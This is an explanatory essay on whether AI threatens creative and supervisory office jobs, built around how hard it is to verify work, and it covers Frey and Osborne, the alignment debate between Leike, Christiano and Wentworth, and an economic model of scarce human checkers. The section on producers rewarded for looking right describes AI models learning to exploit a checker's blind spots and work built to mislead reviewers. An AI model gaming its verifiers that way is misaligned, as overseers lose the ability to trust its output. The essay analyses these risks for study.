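# Creative and supervisory office jobs, and the problem of building AI that checks work

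## Creative and supervisory office work, and why it was thought safe from automation

Economists and computer scientists long regarded creative and supervisory office jobs as hard to automate. Creative work includes designing a product, writing a campaign or planning research. Supervisory work involves running a team and deciding whether what it produces is fit to use. Both now face generative AI, which produces text, images or program code on request. But producing work, which AI researchers call generation, is only part of a job. Somebody also has to check whether the work is correct and good enough to use, a step known technically as verification. How safe creative and supervisory jobs remain depends a good deal on whether AI can do the checking as well.

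Suppose a head of marketing asks a finance manager to approve a budget of $400,000 for next year, and sends a spreadsheet with a two-page justification. A careful manager starts with input checks, which concern the brief, the data and the assumptions. The manager checks whether the salary lines come from the current payroll or last spring's, and whether the exchange rate matches the one other departments use. The manager also checks whether the board asked for flat spending, in which case even a well-argued 8% rise doesn't meet the brief. Output checks concern the finished document, including whether the lines add up to the total, whether the increase has an explanation, and whether the sum leaves enough for everyone else.

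A manager who checks only the output can miss a bad input. If the payroll figure is out of date, the spreadsheet will still add it up correctly and the total will look reasonable.

### The 2013 forecast and its three bottlenecks

The best-known case that creative and supervisory office jobs were safe from automation came from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies technology and work, and Michael Osborne, who specializes in machine learning. They estimated how susceptible 702 US occupations were to automation by computers and robots, and put 47% of US employment in the high-risk group.

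Frey and Osborne began with a workshop, where they and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if the group thought that the equipment then available could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They labelled only the occupations they felt surest about. Frey and Osborne then took nine ratings for each occupation from O\*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes what jobs require. They trained a statistical model (a Gaussian process classifier) to predict the labels from the ratings, and used it to score all 702 occupations. The model estimates a hidden "automatability" value *f* for each occupation and converts it to a probability with the logistic formula P = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), so a value of zero means even odds. Frey and Osborne counted a probability above 0.7 as high risk and one below 0.3 as low.

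The nine ratings stood for three "engineering bottlenecks", abilities that machines lacked. Perception and manipulation covered dexterity and work in cramped spaces, which matter little in an office. Social intelligence covered negotiation, persuasion, care for others and awareness of how people react. Creative intelligence covered originality and knowledge of the fine arts.

Their explanation of the creative bottleneck was already about checking. Following the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, they defined a creative idea as one that is both new and valuable. Newness was not a great obstacle even then, since a program called AARON had drawn thousands of pictures and another, EMI, had composed music in the style of known composers. The hard part was stating what people value clearly enough for a program to test its own output, and people's values differ between cultures and change over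 time.

Frey and Osborne trained the model on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, repeating this a hundred times. It averaged 0.894 on a scale where 1 is perfect sorting and 0.5 is guesswork. This is good evidence that the labels were consistent with the ratings but no evidence that they were right, since the model was scored only against the group's own opinions. Frey and Osborne concede that nobody can tell whether an occupation is truly automatable until somebody automates it. Many readers took the 47% as a forecast of jobs lost within 10 to 20 years. Frey told Todd (2019), in *The Jobs Robots Can’t Do (At Least Not Yet)*, that the paper "did not really say that". The misreading was easy to make, because Frey and Osborne described these as jobs that machines could take over "perhaps over the next decade or two", though they declined to estimate how many machines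 actually would.

For office work the individual scores are more interesting than the headline.

| Occupation | Estimated probability of automation |
|---|---|
| First-line supervisors of office and administrative staff | 0.014 |
| Chief executives | 0.015 |
| Art directors | 0.023 |
| Editors | 0.055 |
| Financial managers | 0.069 |
| Proofreaders and copy markers | 0.84 |
| Budget analysts | 0.94 |
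| Accountants and auditors | 0.94 |
| General office clerks | 0.96 |
| Inspectors, testers and sorters | 0.98 |

The 2013 paper puts the probability of automation at 0.069 for financial managers, who approve budgets, and at 0.94 for the analysts who go through those budgets line by line. None of the nine job ratings behind these estimates measures checking. Managers were rated fairly safe because their jobs call for negotiation, persuasion and originality, while most jobs that consist mainly of checking were rated likely to be automated. There are exceptions on both sides (compliance officers came out at 0.08, compensation and benefits managers at 0.96), but the paper doesn't support the idea that checking in itself protects a job from automation.

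Employment has fallen sharply among US proofreaders, whose work is almost entirely checking. *Expertise*, a set of lecture slides by two MIT researchers (Autor and Thompson, 2026), shows proofreader employment 17% below its 1980 level in 2000 and 60% below it in 2018, while proofreaders' hourly wages rose faster than other workers'. Autor and Thompson's theory predicts that employment falls and pay rises when machines take the easier tasks in an occupation and leave the harder ones. *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), found a further 33% drop in employment between 2019 and 2024. Neither set of figures isolates the effect of AI, and most of the decline came before generative AI existed.

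### What generative AI changed

Frey and Osborne revisited their forecast ten years later in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), shortly after OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam, and withdrew a fair amount of it. They wrote that AI could now replace people in many remote social tasks, and they expected telemarketers, travel agents and call-center operators to disappear. They also wrote that AI could recombine existing styles and ideas into creative work good enough to sell, and they expected copy editing to disappear too.

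They still thought three things protected people: trust built in person, high stakes and real novelty. On trust, they noted that Amazon gives big brands such as Nestlé a human account manager and leaves smaller contracts to AI. Stakes matter because a firm can delete a bad paragraph but cannot reverse a fatal accident. On novelty, AI does best with a known goal, such as the score in a game, and they asked what anyone would tell it to optimise for if the aim were something entirely new. They suggested that no prompt would have produced Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, the urinal he exhibited as a sculpture. This is the same obstacle as in 2013, because a machine can make endless variations but somebody has to know which one is good.

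Frey and Osborne also observed that people using generative AI write a prompt, select from the outputs and usually edit their choice, and that much of the creativity lies in the prompting and selecting. A designer who works this way does something close to the finance manager's job, getting the brief right and then judging the result. They did not think this made designers' pay safe. They compared the change to Uber's arrival in the taxi trade, where satellite navigation let newcomers work without knowing the streets and incumbent drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10%.

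In their reappraisal, Frey and Osborne thought that language models might be close to the upper limit of their abilities and that larger ones would add little, but the models have since gone far beyond that point. Broady and colleagues even say that generative AI has overcome the creative bottleneck, though some of their evidence supports only a narrower conclusion. They cite an experiment in which people rated ChatGPT's jokes as funny as human jokes or funnier. This is a striking result about producing jokes, but it doesn't show that AI can judge them, because people did the rating.

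### Verifiers, errors and ground truth

A verifier is a person, program or AI model that accepts or rejects work, and its reliability can be measured by two error rates. Suppose the marketing budget has 100 lines, 20 of them wrong, and a verifier checks them all. It catches 16 of the wrong lines and accepts the other 4. Accepting wrong work is called false acceptance, and the rate here is 4 in 20, or 20%. The verifier also rejects 8 of the 80 correct lines. Rejecting correct work is called false rejection, and the rate here is 10%. Both rates can be calculated only if there is a ground truth, an independent fact to check each verdict against, such as the signed contract behind each line.

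The marketing department has to spend an afternoon explaining false rejections, while false acceptances go into the company's accounts. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. This verifier gives the right verdict on 88 lines out of 100, only 8 more than it would get right by accepting every line.

The share of accepted lines that are wrong also depends on how many errors the budget contained to begin with, so a checker who is good enough for a careful analyst may not be good enough for a careless one. Of the 76 lines that the verifier accepts here, 4 are wrong, or about 5%. If the budget had 50 wrong lines, the same verifier, with the same error rates, would accept 55 lines, of which 10 would be wrong, or 18%.

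Ground truth is also available for only some of this work. A company can check an advertising agency's fee against the contract, but no document shows whether it should hire the agency. Machine translation had plenty of ground truth. *The Future of Employment* recounts that Google could measure its translation software against United Nations documents, which human experts translate into six languages. In 2023, Frey and Osborne made a related point about hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. Software can look up whether a cited reference exists, so that problem may be fixable, but most statements have no such simple test. Without ground truth, a verifier's mistakes are hard to count and even harder to reduce.

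### The argument about supervisors

With these terms the case for the safety of supervisors, and the threat to it, fits into four steps.

1. Much of a supervisor's work consists of checking what goes into a piece of work and what comes out.
2. If AI can produce the work but cannot check it reliably, an organisation still needs someone to check it. The supervisor stays, even if the worker does not.
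3. If AI can check reliably too, it can take over much of the supervisor's work along with the worker's.
4. The safety of supervisory jobs therefore depends on how well AI checks, more than on how well it produces.

The argument requires only that AI could come to both do the work and check it. It does not depend on the separate, disputed claim that checking is easier than doing.

Frey has since moved close to the second step. *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), written for Social Europe, describes a "verification tax": wherever someone is accountable for a result, AI output is a draft, and the net gain is the time saved in drafting minus the time spent checking it. The work shifts "from producing to supervising". Frey cites a field study in which an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% in customer support, where answers are fairly standard and easy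 to judge. In a randomised trial, by contrast, experienced programmers took about 19% longer with AI tools. Both results fit the idea, but the trial supports it less strongly than it seems to, because the programmers spent time prompting and waiting as well as reviewing, and the tools dated from early 2025.

In practice, workers may become supervisors of AI. According to *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, software engineers now mainly check and maintain code that AI writes. Frey warns that when firms hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts because AI writes the first draft, they also train fewer people who could later tell a good draft from a bad one.

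The third step requires a specification, an exact statement of what the work must do, as well as a reliable verifier. The online essay *Don't write off human labor yet* states that AI may well execute the work, given a specification and a means of verifying that the output matches it. Somebody has to supply that specification. An AI model can compare every budget line with its contract, but it can't check the budget against the board's wish for flat spending unless that wish is in its instructions or it has access to the minutes. Input checks may well outlast output checks for this reason.

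AI can affect supervisors' jobs before it becomes fully reliable. If the verifier in the example is good enough that the finance manager only has to check the 24 lines it rejects, the manager can review several budgets in the time one used to take, and the company may need fewer managers. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, by the economist Joshua Gans, cites a more hopeful remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that when machines do 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. Whether that keeps as many people employed depends on how much more of the work customers want once it gets cheaper.

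### What supervisors do besides checking

The first step is probably the weakest. Of the tasks Frey and Osborne found listed for chief executives in 2013, only approving contracts is clearly a form of checking. The others were conferring with board members and staff, coordinating activities, resolving problems, and negotiating contracts.

Supervisors also motivate people and settle their quarrels, which no verifier does, however low its error rates. In 2023 Frey and Osborne expected people who can motivate and convince others face to face to do well. As evidence against this, Broady and colleagues cite a University of Geneva study in which several language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people. But a high score on such a test doesn't show that a model can get two colleagues to work together again. Supervisors' work motivating people also depends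 on having staff to supervise, which the 2013 scores didn't take into account. Supervisors of office staff scored 0.014 and general office clerks 0.96, but the model scored every occupation separately, so the supervisors' score didn't reflect the effect of losing the clerks they supervise.

Someone has to set goals before anyone can check the work, because a verifier needs a standard to apply. For example, someone has to decide whether the company should spend more on marketing and less on offices, and that choice depends on what the owners want and what risks they will accept. AI can propose options and work out their consequences, but it cannot look up the right choice because there is no ground truth.

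Supervisors also answer for mistakes. A manager who signs a budget takes the blame if it is wrong, and Frey lists law, medicine, regulated finance, engineering and public policy as fields where someone must take responsibility for the result. A program cannot lose its job or its licence, so this duty could stay with people even if AI became the better checker. But it might not keep many of them in work, because a company could retain one manager to sign for budgets that ten used to check.

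## Whether checking work is easier than doing it

Many AI researchers think most work is easier to check than to do. If they are right, supervisory jobs are less secure, because one person could check the output of many AI systems, and an AI model that can do a job could probably check it too. The clearest evidence comes from puzzles and arithmetic, where anyone can count the steps needed to solve a problem and to check the answer.

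### Sudoku, factoring and the class NP

A sudoku player fills a grid of 81 cells so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9. A hard puzzle can take an hour of trying digits and undoing them. Checking a finished grid takes 243 glances, nine for each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, plus a check that the printed digits are unchanged. The difference widens on larger grids, because checking still takes three glances per cell while the worst-case work of the published solving methods grows exponentially.

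Factoring a number is also harder than checking the factors. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 221 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm that 13 × 17 = 221. For a 200-digit number, trying every possible divisor could take around 10^100 divisions, whereas multiplying two 100-digit factors on paper takes about 10,000 one-digit multiplications. Faster factoring methods exist, but the published ones for ordinary computers still slow down steeply as the numbers get longer.

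Computer scientists put such problems in a class called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. For the question "does this sudoku have a solution?", the evidence is a completed grid. Another class, P, holds the questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given evidence. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that the reverse is false, which would mean that some problems are harder to solve than to check. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described the question as unsolved on 28 November 2026. On the same day, Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026) reported talk of unpublished AI results, but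 such talk is not a proof either way.

A recent result in number theory shows how much easier checking work can be than doing it. In the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros, a possible exception that had troubled number theorists for decades, do not exist. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案*, the proof was eight pages long and the Oxford mathematician Ben Green shortened it to five, which an expert can check in a few hours.

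For problems in NP, only "yes" answers are guaranteed to have a quick check. A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but nobody knows how to give a comparably short proof for every sudoku that has none. The claim that a budget contains no errors is more like the claim that a sudoku has no solution, because the checker has to rule out every possibility.

Whether a quick check exists can also depend on whether anyone has thought of it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of language models as checkers, found that they helped most on sudoku, 3SAT (a logic puzzle) and two sets of maths problems. It contrasts the puzzles with multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers), which it treats as having no shortcut for checking the product, although computers have had one since the 1970s. The shortcut is to multiply both sides of the equation by a random column of numbers and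 compare the results. This takes on the order of n² steps for an n-by-n matrix, against n³ for redoing the multiplication in the ordinary way. One round catches a wrong product at least half the time, and a few more rounds make a miss very unlikely.

### The case that checking is easier in ordinary work

Jan Leike, who then worked at OpenAI on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), extended the idea well beyond mathematics. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he calls it a very general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. For example, sports fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one.

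Leike's argument about jobs applies most directly to supervisors. Companies can't practically spend as long assessing employees as the employees spend working, so assessors take much less time. He argues that if their assessments carried no information, promotions and firings would be close to random, and companies that skipped assessment would outcompete those that did it. This is a decent argument that brief checking is better than none, but it doesn't establish how many bad budgets get through.

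Leike also thinks that AI can make human checking easier. He told researchers in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) that people are poor at finding every bug in a large program, but a programmer can confirm a bug fairly easily if an AI model points to a line of code and an input that makes it fail. He would repeat the step, using AI assistants that people can check to help them check harder work, though he admits that it gets difficult to know when to trust the assistant. Another limit follows from the point about "yes" answers, since a checker who confirms ten bugs still doesn't know whether there is an eleventh.

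Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made the boldest version of the claim. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) disputed the view that people couldn't check an advanced AI's research proposals, writing that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain." When a reader asked for examples, he said that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one, and that testing a graphics chip is much easier than building it. He said software is also easier to check than to write, provided the checker can run it, get clear explanations and have the programmer write good tests. Those conditions are hard to meet in office work, since nobody can run a marketing plan before adopting it.

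Language models show something similar with facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them as they learned. The models could tell whether a statement of a fact was right before they could supply the answer themselves. But when the researchers then trained them on a changed answer, the models gave the new answer when asked, yet still confirmed the old one as well as the new. A model that checks a budget from memory might therefore accept last year's tax rate as readily as this year's.

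### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, thinks the general claim is wrong and that the appeal to NP is close to circular. NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. It can therefore show only that checking is easier than solving *among problems that are easy to check*, not how much ordinary work is of that kind.

His counterexample is the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will finish or run forever. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since one line that prints "hello" will do, but no method can decide for every program whether it halts. To see why, suppose a program H always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "halts" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". H is wrong about D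 either way, so H cannot exist. Even very short programs can be hard to judge. A few lines of code can test whole numbers one after another and stop at the first counterexample to a mathematical conjecture, so determining whether that program halts would settle the conjecture.

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, applies the objection to everyday work. Suppose someone building an app pays a contractor to write part of it and receives a large chunk of code. The buyer wants to know whether the code does what they need and whether it has security holes. Tools can prove such things, but only against an exact specification, and Wentworth thinks writing one takes at least as much work as writing the code.

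He thinks the same problem affects most things in his house. If he researched any one of them in depth, he expects he would find flaws that make his life worse and that he missed when he bought it. For example, he has often had a sore neck at his desk, and only later worked out that the chair and screen put his head at an awkward angle. Because buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Leike used consumer goods as evidence for the opposite view, but concedes that nutritional supplements are often poor because testing them takes laboratory equipment. Both accept that markets work badly where buyers can't see quality, but they disagree about how common that is.

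One commenter on Wentworth's post replied that a fridge's hidden flaws don't matter to the argument unless building a better fridge would be easier than finding them. The commenter is right, so many of Wentworth's examples show that checking is hard, but not that it is harder than doing the work. That distinction is less comforting for a company, which delegates work to save effort and then has to deal with any flaws the check missed.

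Another commenter objected that choosing a fridge isn't a hard computation, because nobody has written down what would make one fridge better than another. That seems right to me as a point about computer science, but it barely weakens Wentworth's case.

The difficulty is now in the specification rather than the computing, as it was for the finance manager with flat spending. Wentworth adds that in most fields the hard part is knowing which questions to ask, and a checker needs expertise to know them.

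### Sending work back

Christiano's main reply to the halting example is that a buyer doesn't have to accept work that is hard to check. A buyer who asks for a program that halts and gets one he can't follow can send it back and ask for a plainer one. Christiano compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is only a millionth of an inch over, checking it takes precise instruments, but the buyer can ask for a taller pile.

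The reply works well when the producer can easily supply evidence. Anyone can pick two large primes and multiply them, but someone who receives only the product may have to factor it to learn whether it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer also sends the primes, the check is quick. The finance manager can likewise make budgets easier to check by returning any that arrive without the contract supporting each line.

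Sending back doubtful work for a clearer version works less well when no clearer version is possible. A company can ask for a clearer case for opening an office in Brazil, but rewriting the case can't show what next year's sales will be. Strict buyers also reject some good work. And buyers still accept bad work when they are wrongly confident in it, because they send back only work that looks doubtful to them.

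### Judging one item at a time

The halting theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but a checker usually has only one program to judge, and many are easy. For example, a reader can quickly see that a program with no loops and no calls to itself will halt. The comparison is also unfair because it sets the easiest program to write against the hardest one to check. Customers want a program that halts and also does something useful, such as running the payroll, and that is much harder to write than one that prints "hello". *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026), a paper on the theory of formal languages, makes the general point that producing something under tight constraints can be at least as hard as analysing it.

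The same paper argues that the real difference is that producers can choose to stay with what they understand, while checkers have to deal with whatever arrives. Restricting what people can submit therefore makes checking easier. Many websites refuse raw HTML, the code behind web pages, from their users because it is hard to be sure that a given piece is harmless. They accept a simpler format that leaves little room for harm. A standard budget template similarly limits what a finance department has to check.

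The difficulty of checking also depends on how much the checker must catch. Christiano says that fraud takes far less effort to detect than to commit, and that a meaningful chance of catching it is enough to make delegation worthwhile. Wentworth answers that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to find every mistake. Both can be right, since the last errors take the most effort to find. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of workers who hand tasks to AI, suggests that checking with intensity s, on a scale from 0 to 1, takes s + s²/2 units of effort. Checking at half intensity takes 0.625 units and at full intensity 1.5, so the second half takes 40% more effort than the first. The formula is only an illustration, but the pattern is sensible because early checks catch the obvious errors, while deeper checks require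 recalculating the work or calling in an expert.

### Producers rewarded for looking right

A checker who sends work back assumes that the next version will be better. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 20% of bad work, and a producer keeps submitting different bad versions until one passes. If the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of ten bad versions gets through is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Each item also becomes harder to judge, because the items that reach the checker are no longer typical.

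An AI model can end up in this position without intending to deceive. If its training rewards approval, it learns to do whatever wins approval, including exploiting the checker's blind spots. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, therefore recommends searching for bad behaviour that a verifier accepts, since training will push the robot towards it. Robotics researchers had not yet run such a search on a verifier learned from data.

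Christiano argues that fooling people is usually harder than doing the job. Someone who tries to make a chip that customers will find useful will normally make a useful chip, because customers run it. This depends on what customers can test. Faking a chip's speed would be harder than delivering it, but a supplement maker can leave out the active ingredient and save money.

Leike is optimistic that checking work is easier than doing it, but he makes an exception for work designed to mislead. If a checker suspects sabotage and so can't safely run the code, he thinks rewriting it might be quicker than checking it. Christiano asks for examples of security holes that are hard to confirm even after someone has pointed them out. Wentworth argues that people would rarely notice such cases, so the lack of known examples proves little. Christiano answers that these disputes can be settled in software,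 because anyone who claims to have found a security hole can demonstrate it by breaking in. He also points to a contest for innocent-looking programs that do something malicious, where laypeople can usually see the trick once someone explains it.

### Verifier's law and the order of automation

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples of some tasks that are easier to check than to do and others that are harder. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task easy to verify. The table applies them to two questions about the marketing budget.

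| Wei's property | Do the lines add up to the total? | Should the company hire this agency? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good answer is | Yes | No, departments want different things |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | No, results take months |
| One can check many answers at once | Yes | No, the company can try only a few agencies |
| The check tracks quality closely | Yes | No, sales also depend on prices and rivals |
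| One can rank answers from better to worse | Yes, by the size of the error | Only roughly |

The law is based on how reinforcement learning works, in which a model makes attempts and receives rewards. In a simple version, the model makes 16 attempts at a maths problem, and a program compares each final answer with the answer key. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. If four attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so a right attempt scores 0.75 above average and a wrong one 0.25 below. The training program then adjusts the model to make the steps in the above-average attempts more likely and the steps in the others less likely. It can do this for millions of attempts without a person reading any of them.

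When people have to supply the verdicts, training is slower and the signal is worse. If seven out of ten competent judges like an advertisement, any fixed verdict will disagree with some of them. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that where people's judgements differ, no verifier that always gives the same verdict on the same work can be perfectly accurate.

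Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reached much the same conclusion in a 2025 post that MarketNews reprinted. He wrote that older software automates what people can specify, while AI automates what they can verify. He expected AI to improve quickly at mathematics and code, and more slowly at tasks that are creative or strategic or that depend on context and common sense. Those slower tasks make up much of the work of designers and managers.

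"Law" is too strong a word, however. A task can be easy to check and still hard to learn, because a model whose 16 attempts all fail gets the same reward for each and learns nothing from them. Factoring is still hard, although its answers have always been easy to check. Wei's evidence also has a selection problem similar to the one Wentworth found in NP. Wei notes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that researchers proposed, but researchers favour benchmarks that are easy to check, so we can infer little from them about other work.

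People can also make a task easier to check. Wei's examples are answer keys for maths problems and test cases for code, which take effort to write once but make every later check quick. A company could do this for some office work by writing down what an acceptable budget must contain. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system that writes verifiers automatically, reports that most tasks collected from real use have no verifier. On a set of computer tasks called Terminal-Bench, the system's verifiers erred mainly by rejecting correct work, while the official ones more often accepted wrong work. If such tools improve, it will become possible to train AI to do more office work, and jobs that are safe now because their output is hard to check may become less secure.

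### Reasons checking can cost more than doing

- The specification may be missing. An automatic check can be exact about its written rules and still miss what their author meant. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), which tested AI agents on tasks such as travel booking and banking, 26 of 71 successful training runs marked as rule violations turned out to involve legitimate actions that the rules wrongly refused. Better checking doesn't remove the work of deciding what to ask for, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats as a separate human cost that grows with the size of the task and with how much of it is new.

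- Defects can be hidden. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before someone found the flaw. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on university mathematics, argues that without a cheap check a verifier needs about as much competence as the author, often more, because "a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid."

- Omissions leave nothing to look at. All 100 lines of a budget can match their contracts while the budget leaves out a contract that the company signed in March. To find it, the checker needs a complete list of contracts from somewhere else, and may have to compile one.

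- Results can take years. Wei's example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test on a population. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites thalidomide, a drug that chemists made before anyone could verify its long-term side effects.

- There may be no ground truth, even afterwards. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. It fails, and the worker who made one connector can't tell whether that part was to blame without a large and expensive investigation.

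- The checker may have to redo the work. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Someone also has to fix the errors that the check finds. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, the expected cost of a delegated task is C_a + C_v + (1 − p)φC_w, where C_a is the cost of using the AI, C_v the cost of checking, p the chance that the AI is right, φ the chance that the check catches an error, and C_w the cost of doing the task by hand. Take a ten-hour task, half an hour of prompting and a check that catches 80% of errors. If the AI is right 70% of the time and checking takes four hours, delegation costs 6.9 hours on average. If the AI is right 40% of the time and checking takes six hours, it costs 11.3, and 12% of the finished work is still wrong.

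## An economic model in which human checking is the scarce resource

If AI makes work cheap to produce while checking stays expensive, companies will run short of people who can check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by business-school researchers Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, models this shortage. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do all the work people do.) In the model, the limit on growth is the time of people experienced enough to judge what AI agents produce, so good checkers become more valuable as AI improves. That would benefit supervisors, but the model also implies that the supply of good checkers shrinks.

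### Two costs, two limits

The model lines up every task in the economy from the easiest to automate to the hardest, and numbers them by *i*, from 0 to 1. In its simpler version, the cost to automate a task is

c_A(i) = i / K

where K combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. Doubling K halves the cost for every task. The cost to verify is

c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S

where w is the checker's wage, t(i) is the time until the truth about the work comes out, and S is the checker's experience. A faulty program can fail within milliseconds, but a bad investment in a start-up may take years to show. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the result without waiting for it.

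Counting waiting time as checking time is debatable. A manager might spend an hour reading the case for an office in Brazil, but the formula counts the years until the sales figures arrive, on the grounds that the checker is responsible all that time. This makes strategy almost uncheckable by definition, and it leaves out the value of a quick review that catches the obvious mistakes.

A firm automates a task if the cost of automating it, c_A, is below the wage w, and can afford to have a person check it if the cost of checking, c_H, is below a budget B. Suppose an office has 100 tasks of equal size. AI can do 60 of them for less than the wage, the firm can afford to check 50, and 35 meet both conditions. The measurability gap is the share of tasks AI can do minus the share the firm can afford to check, here 60% − 50% = 10 percentage points. The verifiable share is the 35% of tasks that meet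 both conditions.

The gap understates the problem in this office. AI can cheaply do 25 tasks that nobody can afford to check, but the gap subtracts the 15 tasks that only people can do and that are easy to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu acknowledge this and attribute the danger to the 25 tasks rather than to the gap.

### Four zones of work

The two limits divide work into four zones. The numbers in the table come from the imaginary office, and the jobs are illustrations.

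| | People can afford to check it | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| AI does it more cheaply | Safe industrial zone (35 tasks): a clerk who matches invoices to contracts | Runaway risk zone (25 tasks): an analyst who forecasts sales in a new country |
| People do it more cheaply | Human artisan zone (15 tasks): an account manager who wins clients in person | Pure tacit zone (25 tasks): a chief executive who rebuilds trust between two departments |

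Most real jobs have tasks in several zones. The finance manager adds up budget lines, which is in the safe zone, and judges whether to hire the advertising agency, which probably isn't.

Cheaper computing moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, and a loss of experienced checkers moves them from left to right. Both can add tasks to the runaway risk zone. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect pay for any measurable work to fall towards the cost of computing, however much training it used to require. They expect firms to end up with people setting goals, people certifying results, and AI agents in between. Wu (2026) calls this shape a sandwich in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*.

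### When a firm gains by skipping the check

Suppose a consultancy sells market reports. Each one costs $2,000 in staff time if a person writes it, or $20 if AI does. One AI report in 20 contains a serious error, which does $20,000 of damage, and a $600 check catches 80% of those errors.

| Cost per AI report | Unchecked | Checked |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | $20 | $20 |
| Checking | $0 | $600 |
| Average damage | $1,000 | $200 |
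| Total cost to everyone | $1,020 | $820 |
| Cost to a firm that pays a quarter of the damage | $270 | $670 |

Checking a report benefits society as a whole, since it costs $600 and prevents $800 of damage. But if clients bear three-quarters of the damage, the firm's share is only $200, so it saves $400 a report by skipping the check. The firm gains from checking only if it pays more than 75% of the damage.

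The model has the same structure. A firm chooses its checking budget B to minimise

C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L

where C(B) is spending on checks, L is the amount of AI labour, s_v is the verifiable share, and τ measures how closely the AI's work matches what people want, with 1 a perfect match. The liability term ℓ is the price the firm pays for each unit of bad work that gets out. When ℓ is close to zero, the firm has almost no reason to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu therefore favour stricter liability and compulsory insurance.

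Skipping the check isn't always a market failure, though. If only one AI report in 100 had a serious error, the check would prevent $160 of damage on average for $600, and everyone would be better off without it. The model barely accounts for this case because it counts only verified AI labour as productive. In the consultancy, clients can use the 95% of unchecked reports that are sound, but those reports add nothing in the model's production equation.

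Catalini, Hui and Wu also write that economic value "remains strictly capped by society's verification bandwidth", but their equations contain no such cap. Verified AI labour equals s_v × L, and s_v depends on the cost of checking each kind of task, not on how many hours the checkers have. In the equations, ten times as many agents produce ten times as much verified work without any extra checkers. In their discussion, they say that checkers would fall behind and have to sample the work instead of reading all of it. That is plausible, but it isn't in the equations, and the argument about scarcity depends on it.

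### Fewer juniors, and experts who train their replacements

The model has two ways for the supply of checkers to shrink. Catalini, Hui and Wu call one of them the "missing junior loop". It is the problem Frey warned of, that firms which give beginners' work to AI train fewer people to judge it later. In the simpler version, the stock of experience S changes at the rate

T_m + T_sim − d × S

where T_m is time spent on routine work, T_sim is time spent on simulated practice, and d is the rate at which experience goes out of date or retires. Experience settles at (T_m + T_sim) / d.

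Suppose people spend half their time on routine work and none on simulations, and experience fades by 10% a year. The stock of experience settles at 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. If AI then cuts routine work to a fifth of people's time, the stock falls gradually towards 2, and the cost of each check eventually rises to 2.5 times its original level. After five years, the stock is still about 3.8 and checks cost 31% more. Firms could prevent the decline by having staff practise on simulated cases for the 30% of their time that AI has freed, but they would be paying for time that produces no output.

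The equation sets learning from checking at zero. But a junior analyst who reviews 50 AI-written budgets a month, and hears from a senior colleague what she missed, surely learns something. She may learn less than she would by building a budget, because she never has to find out where the payroll figure comes from, but how much less is an empirical question.

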